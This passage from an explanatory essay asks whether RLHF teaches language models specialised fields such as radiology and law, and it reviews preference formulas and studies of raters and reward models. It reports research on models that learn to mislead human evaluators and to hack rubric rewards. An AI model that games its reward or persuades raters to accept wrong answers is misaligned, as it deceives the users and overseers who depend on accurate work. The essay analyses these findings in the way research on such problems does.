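# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback teach language models to understand specialised fields?

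## The claim and the training method it concerns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices. People read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developer then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text a user typed, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. ChatGPT made the method widely known later that year. A common claim is that RLHF makes a model more helpful in general but does not necessarily teach it the reasoning that fields such as medicine and law require.

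*CorBenchX* (2025), a dataset for testing whether models can correct mistakes in radiology reports, includes a real chest X-ray report that describes "minimal plate-like left basal atelectasis", a thin band of collapsed tissue at the bottom of the left lung. An altered copy differs only in placing the band in the right lung. If the altered copy were better written, with full sentences and a clear summary at the end, someone who could not read the X-ray, or did not have it, would reasonably prefer that copy.

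Report-writing systems make mistakes of this sort. Radiologists who checked chest X-ray reports generated by *TransXplainRRG* (2026) found errors in the location and side of medical devices. A language model used to refine the wording also changed the interpretation or certainty of some findings.

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example, with one report placing an opacity in the left lower lobe and the other placing it in the right. A radiologist comparing the reports knows that the choice depends on the word "left" and which patch of the image supports it, but the training method receives only the information that one report was preferred.

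### From raw text to a preferred answer

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of its current models, reports a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, with particular emphasis on long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. The model has therefore trained on a great deal of specialist text before it receives any human feedback.

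Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced "George W. Bush" and then continued with the governor of Florida, a stray search query and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), replied that Bush was president in 2006 and had served two terms. Both models gave the right name, but this is a very easy question, and the example leaves open what post-training does for a hard one.

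The first step of post-training is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. According to the RLHF Book, this step mostly teaches the question-and-answer format and a basic ability to follow instructions.

Next the developer draws two answers from the fine-tuned model for each of many prompts and asks people to mark the better one. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The largest companies still collect these preferences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers hired through data work platforms who help with "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material.

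People cannot read every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a reward model to judge answers in their place. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model, altered to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the reward model's purpose as predicting which output the labelers would prefer. Whether an answer about the lung is true therefore affects the number only insofar as it influenced the labelers' choices.

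In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. In SFT the model learns to copy one particular answer, whereas in RLHF it learns from whole answers it has written, including examples of what to avoid.

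### The formulas

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $x$ for the prompt, $A$ and $B$ for two answers to it, and $r(x,A)$ for the reward model's score for $A$. The probability that a person prefers $A$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters: adding ten points to every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices as they were.

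To fit the reward model, the developer minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

In the example of the two X-ray reports, if 73 of 100 labelers pick the polished report that names the wrong lung, the best-fitting reward model scores it one point above the correct report. If the reports are equally well written and the labelers cannot tell which side the band is on, they split evenly, and the best-fitting gap is zero. In both cases, the reward model correctly fits the labelers' choices.

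The reinforcement learning step then solves the following problem:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model under training, which assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally taken after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from that copy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers generated by $\pi_\theta$, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this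 divergence.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that without the penalty, a model can start producing gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward.

The problem has an exact solution, and it is worth having in view:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

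The ideal trained model $\pi^*$ takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. (The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to"; the results still have to sum to 1.) Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either X-ray report, and the reward gap is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the favoured report becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training stops well short of the exact optimum, but a modest preference among labelers can still lead the model to give the favoured kind of answer almost every time.

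Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a study of models that read pathology slides, sets out the reasoning. Rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to one prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimise directly on preference pairs:

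$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $g(y)$ measures how much more likely the answer $y$ is under the model being trained than under the reference model, and the other symbols mean the same as before. As *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is again typically the SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one stage of training). At the start, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. If both gain by the same factor, the loss does not change. RLHF, DPO and their variants make up preference training.

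### Rewards from other places

The reward $r$ in the RLHF objective does not have to come from people. *SWE-Critix* (2026) uses the same formula, including the KL penalty, to train a model that judges the work of coding agents. The reward is +1 when the model's verdict matches the result of the software tests and −1 otherwise. This is a correctness reward, which depends on whether an answer can be confirmed as correct, not on whether anyone liked it. For the X-ray, a correctness reward could compare the side given in the report with the side radiologists had confirmed, and the polished report would then score zero, however well it read.

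Correctness rewards also have practical advantages. The engineering guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. A learned reward model, by contrast, has flaws that training can exploit. But correctness rewards require a task that a program can check, and open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers left out RLHF because a program could check the responses to every prompt in their reinforcement learning data.

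Rubric rewards handle some of the cases in between. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. In the scheme that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes, a language model judges each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. A radiology rubric could give most of its points for naming the correct lung and none for style, but it would still be a proxy for the quality of the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that training pushes a model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which can differ from doing what the rubric's writers intended.

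Developers now combine all of these methods. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA first uses correctness rewards across many kinds of task, then trains on software engineering, and last applies RLHF "to improve instruction-following behavior, robustness, and overall interaction quality". The stated aims of that last stage do not include specialist knowledge.

Six months later NVIDIA combined correctness rewards and RLHF more closely. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the two run at the same time, and the system sends each sample to a checker or a reward model depending on the task. In one task environment, the model searches company filings and answers financial questions from the evidence. NVIDIA then trained several specialised copies of the resulting checkpoint as teachers. The reasoning teacher was trained on a mixture that was 90% science. The alignment teacher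 learned mainly from RLHF, though even its score was an average over separate rubric items. A single student model then learned from the teachers, token by token, on answers it had written itself. The alignment teacher supplied 20% of the prompts in the first round of this training and 30% in the second.

The finished model's benchmark scores don't show how much of its skill with balance sheets came from RLHF. It gained some skill even before post-training. NVIDIA also trained the base model on additional software repositories and coding records, then compared versions with and without this extra data, applying the same experimental SFT to both. In one test set-up, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 48.4% to 61.8%, a gain that involved no preference pairs.

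DeepSeek has moved further from the classic recipe. For tasks that are hard to check, it dropped the conventional reward model and had the language model itself grade answers against rubrics, with only a small set of human annotations. It then merged more than ten teacher models into one. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets, so their results reflect the effect of the whole mixture. How good or bad a model is at medicine after RLHF therefore doesn't show whether RLHF taught it medicine.

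### Following instructions and understanding a field

The claim also depends on two terms that people use loosely. Both need definitions based on behaviour that an outsider can check, because no one can introspect on a model's behalf to find out whether it understands lungs.

Instruction compliance means answering in the form, tone and scope the user asked for. For example, if a user asks for an X-ray report of under eighty words that puts the findings first and gives no treatment advice, a careful reader can check whether the report complies without looking at the X-ray.

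Domain understanding means that a model's answers depend on the facts that determine correctness in a field, stay the same when irrelevant details change, and remain accurate on new cases. If two X-rays are similar except that the band of collapsed lung is on opposite sides, the model should report a different side for each. The reported side should not change if the request is reworded or the patient's name is altered. The model should also get the side right on images from a hospital that contributed none of its training data. A model that always writes "left" would do well on a test set in which most bands are on the left, but it would fail on X-rays with the band on the right.

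An answer can follow the requested format without being correct, and vice versa. A report can meet every formal request but name the wrong lung, and a blunt two-word answer can be right without following the format.

OpenAI's labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The InstructGPT models also followed explicit constraints more reliably. These results are strong evidence of better compliance. The labelers' ratings did not test whether the small model knew more than GPT-3, and it would be odd to infer that it did when GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger.

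### Three claims in one

"RLHF makes models helpful without teaching them specialised fields" runs together three statements, each with its own test.

One version of the claim is that human choices carry too little specialist content. If labelers respond mainly to fluency, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will contain very little radiology. Medical text makes this worse, because *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes the important findings as heavily intertwined with unimportant differences in wording. The claim would be false wherever the labelers are specialists who can see the image and choose by what it shows. Researchers can test it using only the choices and the reward model, before training a language model with them.

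A separate claim is that the preference training update does not put specialist content into the model, even when the choices it trains on are full of it. The update only shifts probability among answers that the model could already give. The exact solution above supports this claim less than it seems to. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can never raise an answer's probability from zero, but language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, and an answer that goes from one in a million to one in two is new for any practical purpose. (The superficial alignment hypothesis is a related but broader claim that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pretraining.) Testing the claim about the update means comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training, on questions that the earlier checkpoint attempted many times.

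The remaining statement is that the gains developers report after preference training do not show understanding. This leaves open whether the models have expertise. Training with correctness rewards has brought models to expert level in some fields, and a preference-trained model may well be an expert too. The objection is that a model's win rate with human judges, or its score on a familiar benchmark, could rise about as much whether it had learned to read the X-ray or to write a more convincing report. A hospital could address the worry about data by training on its own radiologists' choices, made with the films on the screen. But if it then scored the model only by how often those radiologists liked its reports, it still would not know whether the model's answer would change if the shadow were in the other lung.

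## What human choices and reward models capture about specialist answers

Early research on human feedback relied on people without specialist training, who missed many errors even in material much easier than radiology.

### Raters without specialist training

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers to judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. A separate group looked for ten kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and distortions of the source material lowered it much less.

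In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and the three researchers checked a sample of the texts themselves. They found factual errors in 24.6% of the authoritative texts, while the crowdworkers reported errors in only 2.2%. For the cautious texts, the figures were 12.5% and 7.1%. The crowdworkers therefore judged the authoritative texts more accurate, although errors were about twice as common in them. The researchers checked only 300 texts, spread over five writing instructions, and they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. The percentages are therefore imprecise, but these limitations are unlikely to explain the elevenfold gap for the authoritative texts. Some of the subjects, such as how to make sloe gin, were easy to look up online.

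If raters miss confident errors, training on their choices might teach a model to make its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by picking one of two options and arguing for it. Readers hired online could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In a parallel experiment, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and they could run their own tests on it.

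After RLHF, people approved the models' answers more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the number of correct answers barely changed. The false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept as right, rose sharply:

| Source of the reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF | All human errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
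| General preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passing the two easiest software tests (programs) | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice is worse than chance. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models using a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and the false-positive rate rose much less.

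The question-answering half of this study has a serious problem, which weakens it as evidence that RLHF teaches persuasion in place of knowledge. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened passage was not enough to answer the question in 86 to 88% of examples. The reward models were not given the passage, so they had no way to check the answers, and the model had little chance of learning which option was right. In the re-run of the original set-up, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

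Chandna and colleagues then corrected the experiment that used general preferences. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human readers. The programming result may be more reliable, though the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem statements.

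Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They wrote that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time cannot check a long article either, which fairly describes much paid labeling. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the evaluator lacks the evidence, like a labeler who never sees the X-ray. Training against that reward model produced better arguments for answers that were correct no more often. With the passage available, training against a reward model built from ordinary people's general preferences raised accuracy by 23 points, without an expert at any stage.

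### Clinicians comparing medical answers

Doctors can notice errors in a medical answer that a crowdworker would miss. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians in more than 28 countries. The clinicians chose between answers from 13 language models without knowing which model had written each one. They also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, and a negative score meant a clinically meaningful failure. Because the same clinician made the choice and gave the scores, the two can be compared.

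Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of its ratings. In 39 to 46% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, the answer clinicians chose had scored no better than the one they rejected. A statistical model predicted clinicians' choices slightly better from surface features, such as length and clarity, than from the safety scores the clinicians themselves gave.

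If that is right, it is bad news for anyone hoping to fix RLHF by hiring specialists. But "no better" includes ties, and separating the ties out changes the picture a good deal. The following figures come from the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, though up to a quarter of those lack scores for the last two criteria:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored worse | Same score | Chosen answer scored better | Better, where the scores differed |
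|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 97% |
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% | 93% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% | 96% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% | 93% |

When clinicians thought one answer was more accurate, they chose it 97% of the time. In most of the comparisons that seem uninformative, the clinician gave both answers the same score. Two good answers should tie on accuracy, and it is then safe to pick the clearer one. Only 19.8% of choices went to an answer with no advantage on any safety criterion, and that figure includes pairs in which both answers were fine.

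Pairs of answers that tie on accuracy still affect training, because the reward model learns something other than accuracy from them. On these figures, such pairs make up more than a third of the data. A hospital that wanted its reward model to learn radiology would do well to train it on pairs of reports that differ in their findings and leave out pairs that differ only in how they read.

The 97% also needs caution, because someone who has already decided which answer they prefer may adjust the scores to match. Hosking and colleagues found something similar when they gave crowdworkers answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although being off-topic doesn't make an answer false. Clinicians may be more careful, but they also agreed with one another less about accuracy than about several broader qualities.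 If a clinician misses an error, the wrong answer gets a good score, and the comparison is recorded in the table as a tie or even as a win for accuracy. The table therefore shows that clinicians act on the errors they notice, but not how many they miss.

The comparison between safety and surface features rests on a measure called McFadden's pseudo-R²:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the clinicians' choices under the fitted model, and $\ell_0$ is their log-likelihood under a coin toss. A value of 0 means that the features don't help predict the choices, and 1 means that they predict every choice with certainty. The clinicians' accuracy and harmlessness scores together gave 0.551, which means that the model using them assigned an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 73% to the answer the clinician chose. Length, clarity and completeness gave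 0.588 (about 75%), and refusing to answer or referring the patient elsewhere gave 0.0002. All the features together gave 0.731 (about 83%).

The difference between 73% and 75% is too small to support the paper's conclusion. The safety and surface groups also overlap heavily. If they measured separate things, their values would add up to roughly the combined figure, but 0.551 and 0.588 add up to 1.139, which is above the maximum possible. Adding the surface features to the rest raises the fit by at most 0.18, and adding the safety scores raises it by about 0.14, so each group predicts most of what the other does. The paper calculates its split of 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for surface by dividing each group's value by the sum of all the groups' values, as if there were no overlap.

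Classing completeness as a surface feature is also odd. If an answer to a patient's question about chest pain leaves out when to call an ambulance, a doctor would call it both incomplete and unsafe. Moving completeness to the other group could easily reverse the order of the two groups.

The ranking of models is even weaker evidence, because the models did not answer the same questions. Only some of them had to interpret images, and on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. GPT-4o, which came last in the preference ranking, failed on 53.3% of the image cases. Llama 3.3 70B had no accuracy failures, but it was never tested on the images. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using their table to compare models directly.

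In places the text and tables of *Preferred, Not Safer* also disagree:

- According to the text, some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for both harmlessness and accuracy. In the table no model has a negative average for harmlessness, and the one negative average for accuracy belongs to the model in ninth place.
- A figure reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and the rate of harmlessness failures. The twelve models in the table give about −0.06.
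- No model in the main table fails on harmlessness more than 18% of the time, yet another table gives failure rates of 22% on short questions and 37% on long ones.
- The conclusion contrasts the preference leader with a "more conservative model" that fails 10.8 points less often. That model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which clinicians ranked second.

A correlation near zero supports the narrower point that a preference ranking doesn't show how often a model fails, but it is poor evidence that clinicians prefer unsafe answers. The comparisons within pairs are the best part of the study because each one holds the question and the clinician fixed. They suggest that a specialist's choice reflects a lot of specialist knowledge whenever the two answers differ in a way the specialist can see.

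### How a missed error reverses the reward

An invented example shows how much depends on noticing. Suppose that every comparison sets a correct answer against a wrong one that is better presented. With probability $q$, the rater catches the decisive error and chooses the correct answer. Otherwise the rater goes by presentation and chooses the wrong answer 80% of the time. The correct answer then wins with probability

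$$P(\text{correct wins}) = q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.8\,q$$

Raters who catch 60% of the errors choose the correct answer in 68% of comparisons, while those who catch 30% choose it in 44%. Raters who catch fewer than 37.5% choose the better-presented wrong answer most of the time.

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into rewards. The best-fitting reward model scores the correct answer 0.75 points above the wrong one at 68%, and 0.24 points below it at 44%. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to write either answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The exact solution to the RLHF problem then makes the correct answer about 1,900 times as likely as the wrong one at 68%, and the wrong answer about 11 times as likely as the correct one at 44%. Both groups of raters notice some of the errors and reject the wrong answer whenever they do, but training on their choices moves the model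 in opposite directions.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help the second group, because the correct answer wins 44% of the time and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

The break-even point also depends on how strong the pull of presentation is. If raters who miss the error choose the wrong answer with probability $s$, the correct answer wins most comparisons as long as

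$$q > 1-\frac{1}{2s}$$

With $s = 0.8$ this gives 0.375 again. Even if raters who miss the error always choose the well-presented wrong answer ($s = 1$), the threshold rises only to one half. Raters who catch more than half of the errors therefore produce a reward that favours correct answers on average, however well the wrong ones are presented.

The average can hide large differences between kinds of error. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and raters catch them with probability $q = 0.9$, while the other half are subtle, with $q = 0.1$. Overall, raters catch half of the errors and the correct answer wins 60% of the time, but it wins 92% of comparisons with obvious errors and only 28% of those with subtle ones. A reward model that can distinguish the two cases will learn to penalise obvious errors and reward subtle ones, as long as they are well presented. In medicine and law, people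 consult specialists to avoid these subtle errors.

The example assumes that an error always decides the choice once a rater catches it. The clinicians' figures of 93 to 97% suggest this is close to true. The number that matters most is then $q$, which can't be measured from preference data alone. To measure it, someone has to know which answers are wrong and count how many of them the raters catch.

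Wen and colleagues did roughly this. Their readers declined to accept 59% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained with the question-specific reward model, and 35% afterwards. Some of those rejections must have been lucky guesses, so the true $q$ was lower in both cases. Flaws in the training set-up make the size of the drop an unreliable guide to RLHF in general. But the drop does show that $q$ isn't a fixed property of the rater, since the same pool of readers caught fewer errors once the model had become better at arguing.

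### Reward models and the law

A reward model may lose some of the information in the labelers' choices, but it may also add legal or medical knowledge from pretraining. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well reward models judge answers to questions about Chinese law. It has 1,331 pairs of answers, and the reward model has to give the better answer in each pair a higher score or pick it directly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

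In one of the pairs, the question is what the local emergency management bureau should do next about a company that has not paid a fine of 70,000 yuan. The worse answer lists three numbered steps with headings: demand payment, impose a daily surcharge, and apply to a court. It describes the surcharge only as "a specified proportion" of the fine. The better answer is a couple of dense sentences, but it gives the rate as 3% a day, capped at the amount of the original fine. Someone who did not know the rule could easily prefer the numbered steps.

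Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model prompted to compare the two answers, was the best judge, picking the better one in 86.85% of cases. The best scalar (single-number) reward model, the type used in classic RLHF, was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 78.14%. Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most reliable judges of legal answers, and that training on general preferences transfers poorly to law.

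The first half of that conclusion is sound as practical advice, but the second half confuses the type of model with its size. The Skywork model is built on Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and scores 75.69% when prompted to act as a judge without any reward training. General preference training therefore added about two and a half points. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B scores 67.36% when prompted, and the Skywork reward model built on it scores 70.85%. At equal size, training on general preferences seems to help a little with legal judgments, and most of the gap to Claude reflects the difference in model size.

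Knowing the law and judging legal answers are also partly separate skills. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 83.5% at judging answers to questions that test legal knowledge, compared with 76.5% for Qwen3-8B. At judging legal drafting, such as indictments and defence pleadings, LegalOne-8B scored 54.8%, not much better than guessing, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.6%.

Giving the judge a reference answer helped more than almost anything else. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 86.85% to 91.81%, GPT-5.2 from 80.54% to 88.73%, and Qwen3-14B from 77.84% to 86.14%. With a reference, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored nearly as high as Claude did without one. On tasks that involved predicting sentences, judgments and similar decisions, GPT-5.2 rose from 78.89% to 93.92%. The judges could evidently compare two answers well enough but often lacked the fact that separated them. Some of the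 gain is nearly automatic, because legal annotators had used the reference answers to write the criteria behind the labels. On drafting, where there is no single right text, the reference made GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 slightly worse judges.

Huang and colleagues also tried to train a legal reward model. They built about 39,000 preference pairs, mostly from judicial exam questions, and had GPT-5.2 score the candidate answers against reference answers. With these they trained two models of similar size, each both as a classic scalar reward model and as a judge that writes out its verdict:

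| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no legal reward training | 75.69% | 65.78% |
| Prompted, with the reference answer | 82.26% | 71.11% |
| Trained as a scalar reward model | 72.95% | 72.58% |
| Trained as a written judge | 78.96% | 70.81% |

Training Qwen3-8B as a written judge added about 3 points, but training it as a scalar reward model took away nearly 3, so Huang and colleagues call the gains limited and inconsistent. For the older Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same data added between 5 and 7 points, about as much as the reference answers did. One possible explanation is that both models ended up with roughly the same legal knowledge from the pairs, and Qwen3-8B already had most of it. The two scalar reward models do end up within half a point of each other, which fits this explanation, but it is a guess based on only two models.

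All of these scores depend on how the benchmark's pairs were chosen. For most tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro first scored the candidate answers against the written criteria, and the researchers kept pairs with a clear difference in score. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and a pair entered the benchmark only if the student agreed with the automatic preference. This check removes many wrong labels, but it also removes questions on which a competent lawyer and a language model disagree, which are the ones a reward model would be most likely to get wrong. Huang and colleagues did not measure how the check affected the scores, but it probably raised them.

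In a separate double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two people agreed 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties. Claude's 86.85% is therefore about as high as these labels make it possible to measure, and it does not represent the share of ordinary legal disputes that Claude judges correctly. Agreement was highest on drafting, at 96%, where the guidelines had given the students the automatic scorer's reasoning to consult. On legal analysis, where they did not have that reasoning, two people agreed only 65% of the time. The students may have relied on the scorer they were meant to be checking, though the samples are small.

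Better judgment led to modestly better legal answers. Huang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write four answers to each question from two other legal benchmarks, then had various reward models pick one. A single answer without selection scored 51.0 on average. Selection by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average to 54.3, while selection by the weakest of the ten reward models lowered it slightly, to 50.9. The ten models ranked in almost exactly the same order on this task as on LegalRewardBench.

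### Judging each step of the reasoning

A rater who judges an answer as a whole may reward a correct answer with faulty reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly diagnoses an immature teratoma, a kind of tumour, but halfway through its reasoning cites a blood test result that does not appear in the case. A rater who checked only the diagnosis would miss this error.

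MedPRMBench tests process reward models, which score each step of reasoning separately. It contains 6,500 medical questions, each with one sound chain of reasoning and one with planted errors, for a total of 113,910 labeled steps. The errors fall into 14 types, including altered numbers, invented findings, missing safety checks and skipped prerequisites. Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the material. Their labels record whether a step is correct, which is a different kind of human feedback from a preference.

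The main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding the faulty steps and one for recognising the sound ones. An F1 score combines the share of relevant steps a judge finds with the share of its findings that are correct. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the general models that received only a prompt, at 75.4%. Smaller open models averaged about 54%, and some of them barely distinguished faulty steps from sound ones. QwQ-32B found 85.7% of the faulty steps, but mainly because it rejected most steps, accepting only 15.9% of the sound ones in the same chains. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, accepted 96.4% of the sound steps but found only 9.7% of the faulty ones.

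Specialist training worked far better here than it did in law. Qwen3-8B scored 57.5% when Zheng and colleagues only prompted it, and 86.6% after they trained it on 6,870 further questions of the same kind. A label on a single step marks where the mistake is, unlike a preference between two long answers, which may explain some of the difference. The same procedure also planted the errors in both the training and test questions, so the model may have learned partly what planted errors look like. But it found more errors in reasoning written by human experts (81%) than in reasoning generated by language models (69%), so it wasn't just recognising machine-written text.

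The trained model caught 97.5% of the faulty steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of those with missing safety checks and 53.4% of those with skipped prerequisites. A wrong dose appears in the text, but to notice that nobody asked about allergies, a judge has to know that someone should have asked. Including training examples with missing safety checks raised detection of that error by 20 percentage points compared with leaving them out, though it also produced a few more false alarms. The overall score changed by only about half a point, too little to show this improvement.

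When the model was trained on labels that physicians had not reviewed, the share of faulty steps it found fell by 6.6 percentage points, and the share of entirely sound chains in which it wrongly flagged an error rose from 2.1% to 5.6%. This is some of the clearest evidence that expert review adds medical content to a reward model, because the two versions differed only in whether the labels had been reviewed.

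Here too, language models helped determine which expert judgments were used. Zheng and colleagues adopted a physician's correction only if at least two of three models supported it, and they discarded 1,600 of 14,982 candidate questions for lack of that support. Some of the rejected corrections were surely mistakes, but others may have reflected knowledge that the models lacked, and the reward model was never trained on them.

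Skill at checking mathematics did not carry over to medicine. The best working process reward model trained on mathematics found only 31.7% of the faulty steps in MedPRMBench. Even the medical model was of limited use for choosing answers. Zheng and colleagues generated 64 attempts at each question from two medical exam datasets and used the model's scores to weight a vote among them. This improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points over a plain majority vote. Choosing the attempt with the highest score was less accurate than the plain vote in five of six tests.

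## Which words in an answer receive the training signal

An ordinary preference pair records which of two X-ray reports the rater preferred, but not why. The training algorithm has to infer whether the rater chose that report for the word "left", its tidy summary, or both. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

### How DPO adds up the words

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to write the margin inside the DPO loss token by token:

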